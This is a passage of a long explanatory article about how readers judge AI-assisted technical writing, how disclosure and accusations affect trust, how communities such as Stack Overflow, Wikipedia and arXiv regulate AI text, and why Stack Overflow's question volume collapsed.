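| Continue only if the ideas seem genuine | about 15% |

Of these respondents, 98% said they would rather read an author's own words, even if awkwardly phrased, than a version polished by a model. Only 23% would respond differently if they knew the author was a non-native English speaker who had used AI for translation or help with the language.

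Respondents volunteered by answering a link on X, Bluesky and LinkedIn, and people who dislike AI writing had more reason to do so. The survey was anonymous, so nobody could confirm that the respondents were developers. The figures show that many readers are very hostile to AI writing, but they can't show what share of all readers feel this way.

People's stated preferences also differ from their reactions to actual text. In the study by Akpinar and colleagues, 69 readers with machine-learning expertise rated research abstracts for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness. Abstracts written by a person and edited by a model got the highest ratings, and fully generated ones got the lowest. The original authors were published researchers, so the experiment didn't test very awkward English, but it suggests that far fewer than 98% of readers would choose the unedited version if nobody told them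 which was which.

Readers who suspect that a text is AI-generated tend to judge its writer more harshly, even when no AI was involved. In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) showed 940 people press releases attributed to fictional freelancers. People had written all of the press releases, but the researchers had edited half of them to be wordier and use rarer words. Participants who were sure that a person had written the text rated their likelihood of hiring the freelancer at about 75 out of 100, compared with about 40 among those who were sure that it was AI-generated.

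Part of that gap may exist because people who dislike a text decide that a machine wrote it. Kadoma and colleagues also prompted suspicion by telling participants that freelancers might have used AI. Even so, a human author who writes "affable villagers" instead of "friendly villagers" apparently risks being suspected of using AI.

How often this happens depends on how well readers judge authorship. If 78% of readers leave whenever they suspect AI, and they mistake human writing for AI as often as readers did in the experiment with magazine articles, a human author would lose about 41% of the readers who don't write with models (0.52 × 0.78) and about 2% of the frequent users (0.03 × 0.78).

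### "AI-generated" as an insult

Book reviews show suspicion outside experiments. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories. GPT-5.2 scored how strongly each review suggested that AI had written the book. A person then checked the scores for 50 reviews, including every one the model had flagged, and almost always agreed.

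| Category | Critical reviews | Reviews that suspected AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 37 | 13 | 35.1% |
| Gardening | 141 | 8 | 5.7% |
| Computer security | 111 | 6 | 5.4% |
| AI and semantics | 131 | 4 | 3.1% |
| Machine theory | 99 | 3 | 3.0% |
| Motivational self-help | 110 | 2 | 1.8% |
| Programming languages | 104 | 1 | 1.0% |
| American history | 130 | 1 | 0.8% |

The 35.1% for books on generative AI comes from only 13 reviews, all about the same three books. Many of the programming-language books were published before ChatGPT, so their 1.0% doesn't show that readers trust programming books. Among books from 2023 or later, reviewers suspected AI in 7.2% of critical reviews of security and programming books, compared with 2.9% for the non-technical categories. The technical figure is based on 97 reviews of 11 books, so Dibia treats the question as unresolved.

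Many of the accusations were mainly insults. Two reviewers blamed AI for books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Of the 36 accusations that Dibia could classify by their evidence, seven had none. Reviewers were also more likely to blame AI when a book was about AI. Among reviews with strong complaints about shallow content, 13.0% of those for books about AI also included suspicions of AI use, compared with 4.4% of those for non-technical books.

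Other accusations came with checkable evidence. Reviewers of one gardening guide wrote that the author didn't exist and that photos showed the wrong plants. Eight books drew accusations from at least two reviewers each, and for four of them the reviewers also cited evidence such as AI-generated images or an author they couldn't trace. Agreement among reviewers is weaker evidence on its own, because several people can independently use the same insult for a dull book.

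Technical books easily attract this insult. All six accusations in computer security concerned guides to CompTIA certification exams, which follow the published list of exam topics and are formulaic no matter who writes them. Both poor and polished writing can raise suspicion. Four of Dibia's reviewers gave poor writing as their main evidence of AI, whereas the skilled readers in the magazine experiment associated AI with perfect grammar.

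Books that reviewers accused of AI use ranked no lower in sales than the others, but the study covered only bestsellers, so it would have missed any books that suspicion had kept off the lists. The most often accused book averaged 4.1 stars, although half of the 18 critical reviewers sampled suspected AI use.

### Why authors keep quiet about AI

Authors who try to prevent suspicion by saying exactly how they used a model usually lose trust instead, according to *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025). *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives some of the results from the study's 13 experiments, which involved more than 5,000 people. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed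 it 20% less.

Disclosing AI use reduced trust even when people said that they had used it only for proofreading, or that a person had reviewed its output. Making disclosure compulsory didn't prevent this. But trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use.

These results give authors a reason to risk not disclosing AI use. Suppose that disclosure lowers trust in an author by 18 points and exposure lowers it by 30. The 30 is invented, but only the direction of the difference matters here. If *p* is the chance of exposure, an author who stays silent loses 30*p* points on average, which is less than 18 whenever *p* is below 60%. An author who used a model to correct some verbs is very unlikely to be caught, and so can expect to lose less trust by staying silent.

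Disclosure is therefore a poor guide to quality. Careful authors lose trust when they disclose minor AI editing, while people who publish unchecked AI drafts can avoid this by not disclosing. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) reports that readers expect disclosure but writers tend not to give it. In the earlier survey of developers who write technical posts, only 27% disclosed using a model.

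The penalty may depend on the audience. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, asked 447 software engineers at Microsoft to review four pieces of code. A short message beside each piece, varied at random, stated whether its author had used AI. What the message said made no detectable difference to the engineers' ratings of the code or its author's competence. Of the engineers, 97.8% used AI to write code themselves.

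Butler and colleagues compare this with a study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. Nearly all of that penalty came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI. But Schilke and Reimann found a loss of trust even among people who used AI frequently.

The kind of work may explain some of the disagreement. A code reviewer can check the code for bugs, while a student can't easily check how a professor graded an essay. Some of the Microsoft engineers may also have missed the message; the researchers didn't ask whether they had noticed it. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools. However, the study was large enough to detect a penalty like the one in China.

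The amount of detail in a disclosure of AI use may matter too. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod and Cools (2026) gave 40 people news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one, and found that not every disclosure reduced trust. The study is too small to determine what a tutorial should disclose. The safest conclusion is that disclosure reduces trust among many audiences, but probably less among people who use AI themselves and can inspect the work.

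### People who are accused

An accusation of using AI is hard to answer because a finished text rarely contains proof of who wrote it. Willison (2026) writes that many people assume a model produces some or all of his blog, partly because he writes about models and possibly because his software inserts em dashes. His policy is to write anything that expresses an opinion or uses "I" himself. He lets models update documentation for his code, but removes any made-up explanation of his reasons. Readers have to take his word that he follows this policy.

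Some people's natural style also resembles what readers expect from AI. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes an autistic professor who was falsely accused of using AI to write emails, and an autistic student whose own professor made a similar accusation. The student thought her "formulaic" writing might be the reason. Many technical style guides also ask for consistency and regular structure. These individual reports don't establish how often autistic writers face such accusations.

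Suspicion can have serious consequences even when the facts are in dispute. Akpinar and colleagues describe a PhD student whom the University of Minnesota expelled in early 2025 after faculty reviewers judged that parts of his exam answers resembled ChatGPT's in style and structure. He said he had used AI only to check grammar. Similar style is weak evidence for such a severe punishment, especially since a detector can make the same mistake as a human reviewer.

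### The case for second-language writers

Hong Minhee, an open-source developer, uses AI models mostly to write documentation and take part in discussions in English. Hong calls them an equaliser, because readers ignore documentation that sounds awkward and writing in English takes non-native speakers much more effort. Hong compares developers who grew up with English and reject all AI-assisted writing to people who have never done housework and mock others for owning a washing machine.

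Hong also explains how non-native speakers can check text they couldn't have written, since many people read a second language much better than they write it. Hong writes in Korean first, works with a model on the English version and then compares it with the intended meaning. This comparison is a check on the wording, provided the author reads closely enough to notice a changed claim. Rachel Andrew's editors have received drafts from experts who didn't notice that a model had changed their code.

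In *Blogging with LLMs as a non-native speaker*, Vincent Bernat, a French speaker who writes about computer networks, shows how small a model's edits can be. The model replaced "another equipment" with "another device", because "equipment" has no plural in English, and changed "has better performance than" to "outperforms". Neither edit affects the technical claim. Bernat marks every page with one of three icons, for little or no AI, AI editing, or AI generation (including translation). For one article he also published each version, from the first draft to the corrected translation, so readers can see what the model did.

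Other programmers limit models to a similar role. Gunnar Morling sees little value in publishing an article written by a model, since readers could ask a chatbot themselves, but accepts suggestions that change a few words. The Italian programmer antirez, who won't spend much more than an hour on a post, believes that a limited English vocabulary and sentences carried over from Italian have made the blog much worse to read. Without AI help, such authors may write a worse article or none at all.

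The figures from Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that many researchers benefit in the same way. After they began using models, researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43% to 89% more papers, depending on the archive, while those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries posted 24% to 46% more. Names are a crude guide to first language, and more papers don't necessarily mean better ones, but the pattern fits with language having been a barrier.

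### What readers think they lose

In its guidelines on using language models, the computer company Oxide describes how generated text affects readers. Writing normally takes more effort than reading, so a reader who struggles with a difficult passage can assume that its author understood it and that it is worth the effort. If a model wrote the passage, perhaps nobody understood it, and the reader may spend an hour looking for meaning that isn't there.

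Doubting that the author understood the material is a stronger objection to a tutorial than disliking certain words. It matters whether the author knew why a setting was necessary, because readers will have to adapt the instructions to systems that differ from the example. Even if a model explained the setting correctly, readers can't rely on the author to answer questions about it.

*The social contract of writing*, an essay that builds on Oxide's guidelines, describes readers' anger at spending time on an article that its author didn't spend comparable time writing, even when the content is correct and well researched. That seems like a poor reason for a reader with a broken server to reject a working answer. The objection makes more sense for an essay, which people often read to learn what its author thinks.

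Oxide makes a similar distinction. It tells employees not to use models to write public or personal text, and it requires that public writing not look AI-written. An employee may therefore have to rewrite a human-written passage because the AI detector Pangram flags it, though Oxide considers this highly unlikely. The guidelines allow generated text in "operational writing", such as system documentation, because readers care about correctness rather than authorship, but a person must still verify the text and take responsibility for it.

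The readers' objection applies much less to an author like Hong or Bernat, who understood the subject before using a model on the text, but a stranger can't easily tell. Suppose that one in ten posts that sound like AI comes from an expert who used a model only for the language, and that a reader needs ten minutes to judge each post. On average, the reader would spend 90 minutes on the other nine posts for every good one. Leaving at once is understandable, though unfair to the expert. Downvoting the post or avoiding the author for good is harder to justify, because both punish someone based on a guess.

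Authors can reduce the need for that guess by putting evidence near the top of an article, such as a command to run, its real output or a link to the first draft. Readers who don't check such evidence may rely on the author's status instead. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors and referees will do this with famous names and universities. The Microsoft experiment shows one problem with relying on status. The engineers ignored the AI label, but they rated the same code higher for quality, readability and security when it was labelled as a principal engineer's work rather than a junior engineer's.

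## How technical communities set rules, and whether the rules work

A reader who leaves a page because it sounds like AI is guessing. A forum, encyclopedia or research archive can set one rule for everyone, but its volunteers then have to decide who has broken it. Technical communities use four kinds of rule. Authorship rules restrict AI-generated text. Evidence rules cover faults anyone can verify, such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. Identity rules limit who may post, and volume rules limit how much each person may post.

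| What the rule acts on | Example | How moderators establish a violation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Stack Overflow's ban on AI-written posts | They judge the text and the account | Deletion, sometimes suspension |
| Authorship | Wikipedia's ban on generated or rewritten article text | Editors judge the text, often after a discussion | Removal of the text |
| Evidence | Wikipedia's fast deletion of unreviewed AI articles | Editors find clear signs that nobody checked the article | Deletion without the usual discussion |
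| Evidence | arXiv's rule on unchecked model output | Moderators find false references or leftover chatbot remarks | A one-year ban, then an extra condition on new papers |
| Identity | arXiv's endorsement of first-time authors | The author has no endorsement | No submission |
| Volume | curl's limit on open pull requests | Maintainers count them | Further proposals have to wait |

### Stack Overflow's ban and the moderators' strike

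Stack Overflow banned AI-generated posts on December 5, 2022, five days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The ban was temporary at first and covers both questions and answers. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* reports the reasons given on the site's help page: people come for human-written answers, models can't reliably cite sources, and anyone who wants an AI answer can easily get one elsewhere.

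Two of those reasons would apply even if every AI answer were correct, because a correct answer still adds little for someone who could have asked a chatbot directly.

Enforcing the ban soon caused a dispute. Moderators had been deleting posts and suspending people they suspected of using ChatGPT. In May 2023 the company that runs the site told them to stop in most cases, because it believed their methods, including detectors, led to too many false accusations. Many moderators went on strike in June. In their open letter, *Moderation Strike*, they objected that the company had made AI-generated content "de facto allowed on the network". The strike ended on August 2, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), after the two sides agreed on what evidence moderators could use.

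The company had good reason to worry about the detectors of the time, which often flagged second-language writers. Even a far better detector would have led to many false accusations on a site that size. Stack Overflow received 109,120 questions in November 2022 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*). If people had written all of them, a 1% false positive rate would have led to about 1,090 false accusations that month. But the moderators were right that a ban has little effect if nobody may enforce it.

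There is little evidence on how well Stack Overflow's ban worked. *Unraveling the Impact*, which compares the site with Reddit, found that the language of Stack Overflow's answers changed after the ban. But the ban came only five days after ChatGPT's release, so there is hardly any record of the site with ChatGPT and without a ban. The comparison depends on Reddit's users having reacted to ChatGPT much as Stack Overflow's did. A change in language also doesn't show how many AI answers the moderators missed. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, describe the ban as imperfectly enforced.

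The company's own position has also become less consistent. According to DevClass, the company has tested an "Answer Assistant" on its network of question-and-answer sites to reduce the number of unanswered questions.

### Wikipedia's two rules

Deleting a Wikipedia article normally takes about a week of discussion. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* explains that this was too slow for articles generated in a minute. Since August 2025, administrators of the English edition have been able to delete an AI-generated article at once if plainly nobody reviewed it. The clearest cases contain a chatbot's remarks to its user or references that can't be real. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* reports that this criterion, known as G15, requires solid evidence, and that more than 200 volunteers have signed up to find and remove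 AI text.

In March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors adopted a much broader rule on AI-generated content. The previous guideline prohibited only generating new articles from scratch. According to Adair (2026) in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, the new one also covers existing articles and had overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. It prohibits using a model to "generate or rewrite article content", with two exceptions (Boing Boing, *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*, 2026).

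Wikipedia editors may ask a model for basic corrections to their own writing and accept some of them after checking, as long as the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate an article from another edition of Wikipedia. According to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, translators must know the other language well enough to confirm the translation is correct, and they must remove anything the model invented and check the original article's sources.

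These exceptions allow roughly the small language corrections that Vincent Bernat accepts from a model. They are sensible, but whether an edit qualifies depends on what the editor did before publishing it. Another editor can't tell from a smooth paragraph whether its author accepted six corrections or had a model rewrite all of it. So the March rule makes expectations clear and gives volunteers grounds for removing text, but it doesn't help them identify which text to remove. The fast-deletion rule is much easier to apply because it covers only articles with obvious faults.

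People were still adding AI text to Wikipedia in October 2026, when its editors updated their list of the most common signs of AI writing. Without a count from before and after March, it isn't clear whether the new rule had reduced the amount.

### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv's moderators check papers before posting them, but they don't review the research as a journal would. In autumn 2025 the archive's computer-science section stopped accepting review and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. Researchers can write these papers without doing an experiment, which makes them particularly easy to produce with a model.

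The rule applies to a type of paper, so moderators don't have to decide who or what wrote each one. The rule is also imprecise. In the study of computer-science papers from 2025, Pangram flagged 43.3% of review abstracts and 23.3% of ordinary ones. At those rates, if arXiv received 100 reviews and 1,000 ordinary papers, the rule would hold back all 100 reviews, including 57 unflagged ones, and could let through 233 flagged ordinary papers.

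In May 2026 arXiv announced a penalty that applies to every kind of paper. If a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors didn't check a model's output, they get a one-year ban. After that, arXiv will accept their papers only if a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted them first. Research Information lists examples of such evidence from Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer-science section. They include false references, a chatbot's offer to make changes to a summary, and a note telling the author to fill in a table with real numbers. Dietterich argues that if the authors missed something like that, readers can't trust anything else in the paper.

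arXiv's policy also mentions plagiarism, bias, errors and misleading content, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). In practice, the high standard of proof limits bans to the most obvious cases. Authors can use a model for the entire paper if they check the result, and authors who delete the chatbot's remarks but leave a subtle mistake in a proof will probably escape a ban. The research-integrity specialists whom Times Higher Education consulted welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

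Even patchy enforcement could deter people who submit in bulk. Suppose moderators check the references in a random 5% of papers and always recognise false ones. The chance of a ban is 5% for someone who submits one careless paper a year, but about 40% for someone who submits ten, because the probability of escaping every check is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A one-year ban from arXiv is also a serious penalty for a researcher who works under a real name. The rule is too new to know whether it has reduced the number of false references.

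arXiv uses an identity rule as well. Established authors have to endorse first-time contributors, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports. An endorsement gives moderators some assurance about a person before they have seen any of that person's work, but it says nothing about whether the new paper is right.

### Rules for code and programming forums

In October 2026 the moderators of r/opensource, Reddit's largest community for open-source software, began a crackdown on AI-generated projects. In *Reddit's r/opensource AI Ban Targets the Wrong Problem*, Smith (2026) warns that restrictions this broad could exclude legitimate developers, many of whom were by then writing code with AI every day. Smith argues that it matters more whether the code is good and whether somebody takes responsibility for it, and contrasts the crackdown with Linux's approach.

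The developers of the Linux kernel accept AI-assisted code and ask contributors to name the tool they used in an "Assisted-by" line. Only a person may sign a contribution, and that person must review it. Contributors can leave out the "Assisted-by" line, just as people didn't disclose their AI use when curl asked about it. But a maintainer can reject bad code or hold the signer responsible without proving that a model was involved.

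A proposal on the Python programming language's forum also avoids the question of who wrote a post. In *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*, a participant drafted a rule requiring people to check the basic accuracy of any material they posted but hadn't written themselves, whether it came from a model or another website. Some members didn't want to allow AI text at all.

The case that started the discussion shows why a broader rule can be useful. The forum's moderators eventually banned the person who had posted the original AI answer, but not for using AI. Later posts by the same person copied old Stack Overflow questions, slightly reworded and without credit, and added a link to a spam site. Under a ban on AI text, the moderators would have had to argue over whether a model had done the rewording, while under the proposed rule they would only have had to find the original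 question.

### What each kind of rule costs

Authorship rules remove correct text along with incorrect text, and they require moderators to judge who or what wrote it, which they usually can't observe. These drawbacks may be acceptable for a site meant to collect human answers. Authorship rules make less sense for bug reports, since such a rule at curl would now exclude every report.

Better detectors have made authorship rules more workable than they were in 2023, though they have helped less with short forum answers. But someone falsely accused of using AI has little evidence to offer in their defense, while someone falsely accused of inventing a reference can produce the paper.

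Evidence rules are fairer, but someone has to look for the evidence. Checking 60 references by hand at two minutes each takes two hours. Software can check whether each paper exists, but a reader with some expertise still has to check whether the paper supports the claim. Checking technical instructions usually takes even longer.

The big advantage of evidence rules is that people who try to get around them often improve their work. To avoid arXiv's penalty for false references, an author has to make sure the references exist. Getting around a ban on AI text may only require removing bold type and asking the model for plainer prose, which leaves any errors in place.

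Rules about who may post save moderators the most time, because moderators can reject strangers' posts without reading them. But these rules also exclude an engineer who has solved one rare fault and wants to post about it once. Stack Overflow's earlier history suggests how much barriers can discourage newcomers. In research that PPC Land cites, 49% of 968 posts by new users met an obstacle, such as being closed, ignored or downvoted without explanation. Limiting posts to trusted accounts doesn't guarantee quality, because established experts also submit drafts they haven't checked.

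Volume rules are easy to apply and don't require anyone to judge authorship or quality. curl's limit of two open pull requests per contributor protects maintainers from a flood of submissions, but it also delays a contributor with five good fixes. A person with ten accounts could have 20 open at once, so the limit works only if accounts are hard to get. Google faces a similar problem when it penalises mass production, because an operator can spread pages over many domains.

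Most technical communities would probably do best with both a low limit on posts from new accounts, which rises as people submit good work, and a penalty for faults anyone can verify. Newcomers can still get in, and moderators need to read only a few posts before deciding whether to trust an account. The penalty will matter most where people use their real names or have spent years building a reputation, because someone who loses an anonymous account that took a minute to open loses almost nothing.

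### Where Stack Overflow's questions went

None of these rules can make people ask questions in public. New questions on Stack Overflow have almost disappeared since ChatGPT came out, and the site's ban on AI text doesn't seem to have prevented the decline.

| Period | New questions on Stack Overflow |
|---|---|
| 2016, the busiest year | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
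| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

These are PPC Land's figures from the site's public database. Cornelißen counted 969 new questions in September 2026, 99% fewer than in the month of ChatGPT's release. The exact monthly figures aren't reliable. PPC Land gave 1,076 questions for June and 1,442 for July, while Cornelißen's later count gave 1,705 and 1,175. The database also leaves out deleted questions, and older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the real decline is probably a little steeper.

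The best early evidence that ChatGPT caused part of the fall comes from *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023; revised in *PNAS Nexus*, 2024). The researchers compared Stack Overflow with four sites they expected ChatGPT to affect less. Two covered mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT was then bad at. The other two were Stack Overflow's Russian edition and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, chosen because OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in Russia or China.

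This method is called difference-in-differences. In its simplest form, it compares two ratios:

relative change = (Stack Overflow after ÷ before) ÷ (other sites after ÷ before) − 1

Suppose weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from 60,000 to 45,000 while posts on the other sites fell from 10,000 to 9,000. The relative change is 0.75 ÷ 0.9 − 1, or −17%, so a general decline that affected all the sites isn't attributed to ChatGPT. The researchers used a regression that also allowed for each site's own trend and for events in particular weeks. Its coefficient was −0.17 on a roughly logarithmic scale, which corresponds to a fall of 1 − *e*<sup>−0.17</sup>, or 15.6%, in questions and answers together. By the end of April 2023 the effect had grown to about 25%.

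For questions alone, the estimate was 12%, with weaker statistical support. Some people in Russia and China got around the restrictions, so the comparison may understate ChatGPT's effect. But the estimate also includes any effect of Stack Overflow's ban, which began within days of ChatGPT's release.

Stack Overflow's problems before ChatGPT can't account for most of its decline since then. Many users blamed its moderators for closing questions too quickly, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* dates a steady decline in questions to about June 2020. From 2016 to 2022, the weekly number of posts fell by about 7,000 each year, to about 60,000. Four more years at that rate would have left about 32,000 posts a week, a fall of nearly half, but the number of questions actually fell by 99%.

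### Asking a chatbot or fleeing bad answers

The evidence that people left because chatbots answered their questions is much stronger than the evidence that they left because AI-written posts had made the site worse.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found larger falls for widely used languages such as Python and JavaScript, which models had seen most often in training. Han and colleagues found a similar pattern over a longer period, using a model to sort a sample of 54,600 Python questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. Easy questions disappeared mostly from subjects that Stack Overflow had already covered heavily. If bad answers had driven people away, it is not obvious why they would mainly have stopped asking questions that a chatbot could handle.

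Han and colleagues conclude that complex, less common knowledge persists, but their percentages are shares of a shrinking total. If the same shares applied to the whole site, the number of advanced questions would have fallen from about 16,000 in November 2022 to about 2,000 in December 2025, a slower decline than for easy questions.

In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 70% of respondents said they ask AI when they need an answer, and 64% said they visit the site less for simple questions. Only 16% said they visit more often to check the sources of AI answers.

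There is less evidence that slop drove people away. Votes on posts hardly changed in the first six months after ChatGPT's release, which would be surprising if bad answers had filled the site. However, readers can also vote for a wrong answer that is well written. The moderators' strike is the clearest case of people withdrawing their work over AI content, and it lasted about two months.

Experts may have had other reasons to leave. Kenny Ching, a researcher at the University of Auckland, followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). They may have disliked AI-written posts, had fewer interesting questions to answer, or had fewer people to read their answers. We can't tell which of these reasons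 mattered from the number who withdrew, and chatbots could have caused the last two even if nobody had posted AI-written text on the site.

Developers didn't need to trust chatbots completely to prefer them. In the 2025 edition of Stack Overflow's survey, 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it, as ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports. The 2026 edition asked about trust in AI output at work and offered more specific choices:

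| Answer in 2026 | Share of 14,304 respondents |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| I don't trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I don't use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow (2026) adds up four of these answers to report that more than 87% of respondents have some trust in AI output, compared with 31% the year before. That overstates the change, because someone who trusts an answer only after checking it could reasonably have chosen "distrust" in 2025. The 48% figure is more informative because it describes people who have found a way to use answers they don't fully trust. A programmer can run a suggested fix and try again if it fails. When that takes a minute, it is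 hard to justify asking strangers and waiting an hour.

### Why experts would keep publishing

For the programmer with a broken build, this is an improvement. But an answer on Stack Overflow also helped everyone who later searched for the same fault, and they could read comments warning that it no longer worked in newer versions of the software. As Cornelißen points out, a chatbot's answer stays in one person's chat history. If 200 people have the same fault, each may solve it privately and leave nothing for the next person to find.

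Models also lose material to learn from. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warned about this in 2023, noting that only the company behind a chatbot can learn from its users' conversations. The problem is most serious for new software, which doesn't have a decade of old questions to draw on. PPC Land also notes that the archive's latest entries increasingly describe older tools.

How much this matters depends on what information a model can get elsewhere. Models now read source code and documentation and run programs, so they can get many answers that once had to come from a forum. They are much less able to detect faults that appear only after months of real use, because somebody has to run the system, notice the problem and decide to write about it.

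Experts have had several reasons to share their knowledge publicly, and AI answers weaken some of them. On Stack Overflow, a good answer earned votes and a public reputation. Stack Overflow admits that AI summaries and chatbots use its contributors' answers without always crediting them. Writers who depend on advertising also lose income. PPC Land describes a randomised experiment with 1,065 Chrome users in which Google's AI summaries, when they appeared, cut clicks to other websites by 39.8%. Before such summaries, a commissioned tutorial that cost $300 would have broken even with 30,000 visits at one cent each. If all those visits came from searches that now show a summary, the tutorial would get about 18,000 visits and lose about $120, while a content farm that spent five cents on its page would still make a profit.

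Other reasons to write are more durable. Companies such as DigitalOcean can keep paying for tutorials that promote their services. Maintainers need manuals for their users. Some developers write because they enjoy it or because it clarifies their thinking, neither of which depends on traffic. So expert writing is unlikely to stop, but more of it will probably come from enthusiasts and companies with something to sell. Independent explanations of dull, rare faults are the most at risk, because documenting them doesn't sell products and few people do it for fun.

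Stack Overflow is trying to create new incentives. In a reply to reports of its decline, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company says that critics confuse a change in how people get knowledge with the loss of that knowledge. It has brought back Developer Story, a profile where developers can show their expertise and contributions, and started a test version of Stack Overflow for Agents, where AI agents share and verify solutions. It also sells companies a system for organising their internal knowledge.

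A public profile could restore some of the credit that chatbots remove, if employers take it seriously. An exchange for agents could preserve fixes that would otherwise stay in private chats, and agents can test much of what they post. But the internal system keeps its contents within each company, so it won't help an engineer elsewhere who runs into the same fault. The company's defence also relies heavily on answers people have already written. The site gets fewer than 1,000 new questions a month, so experts have very few occasions to write more.
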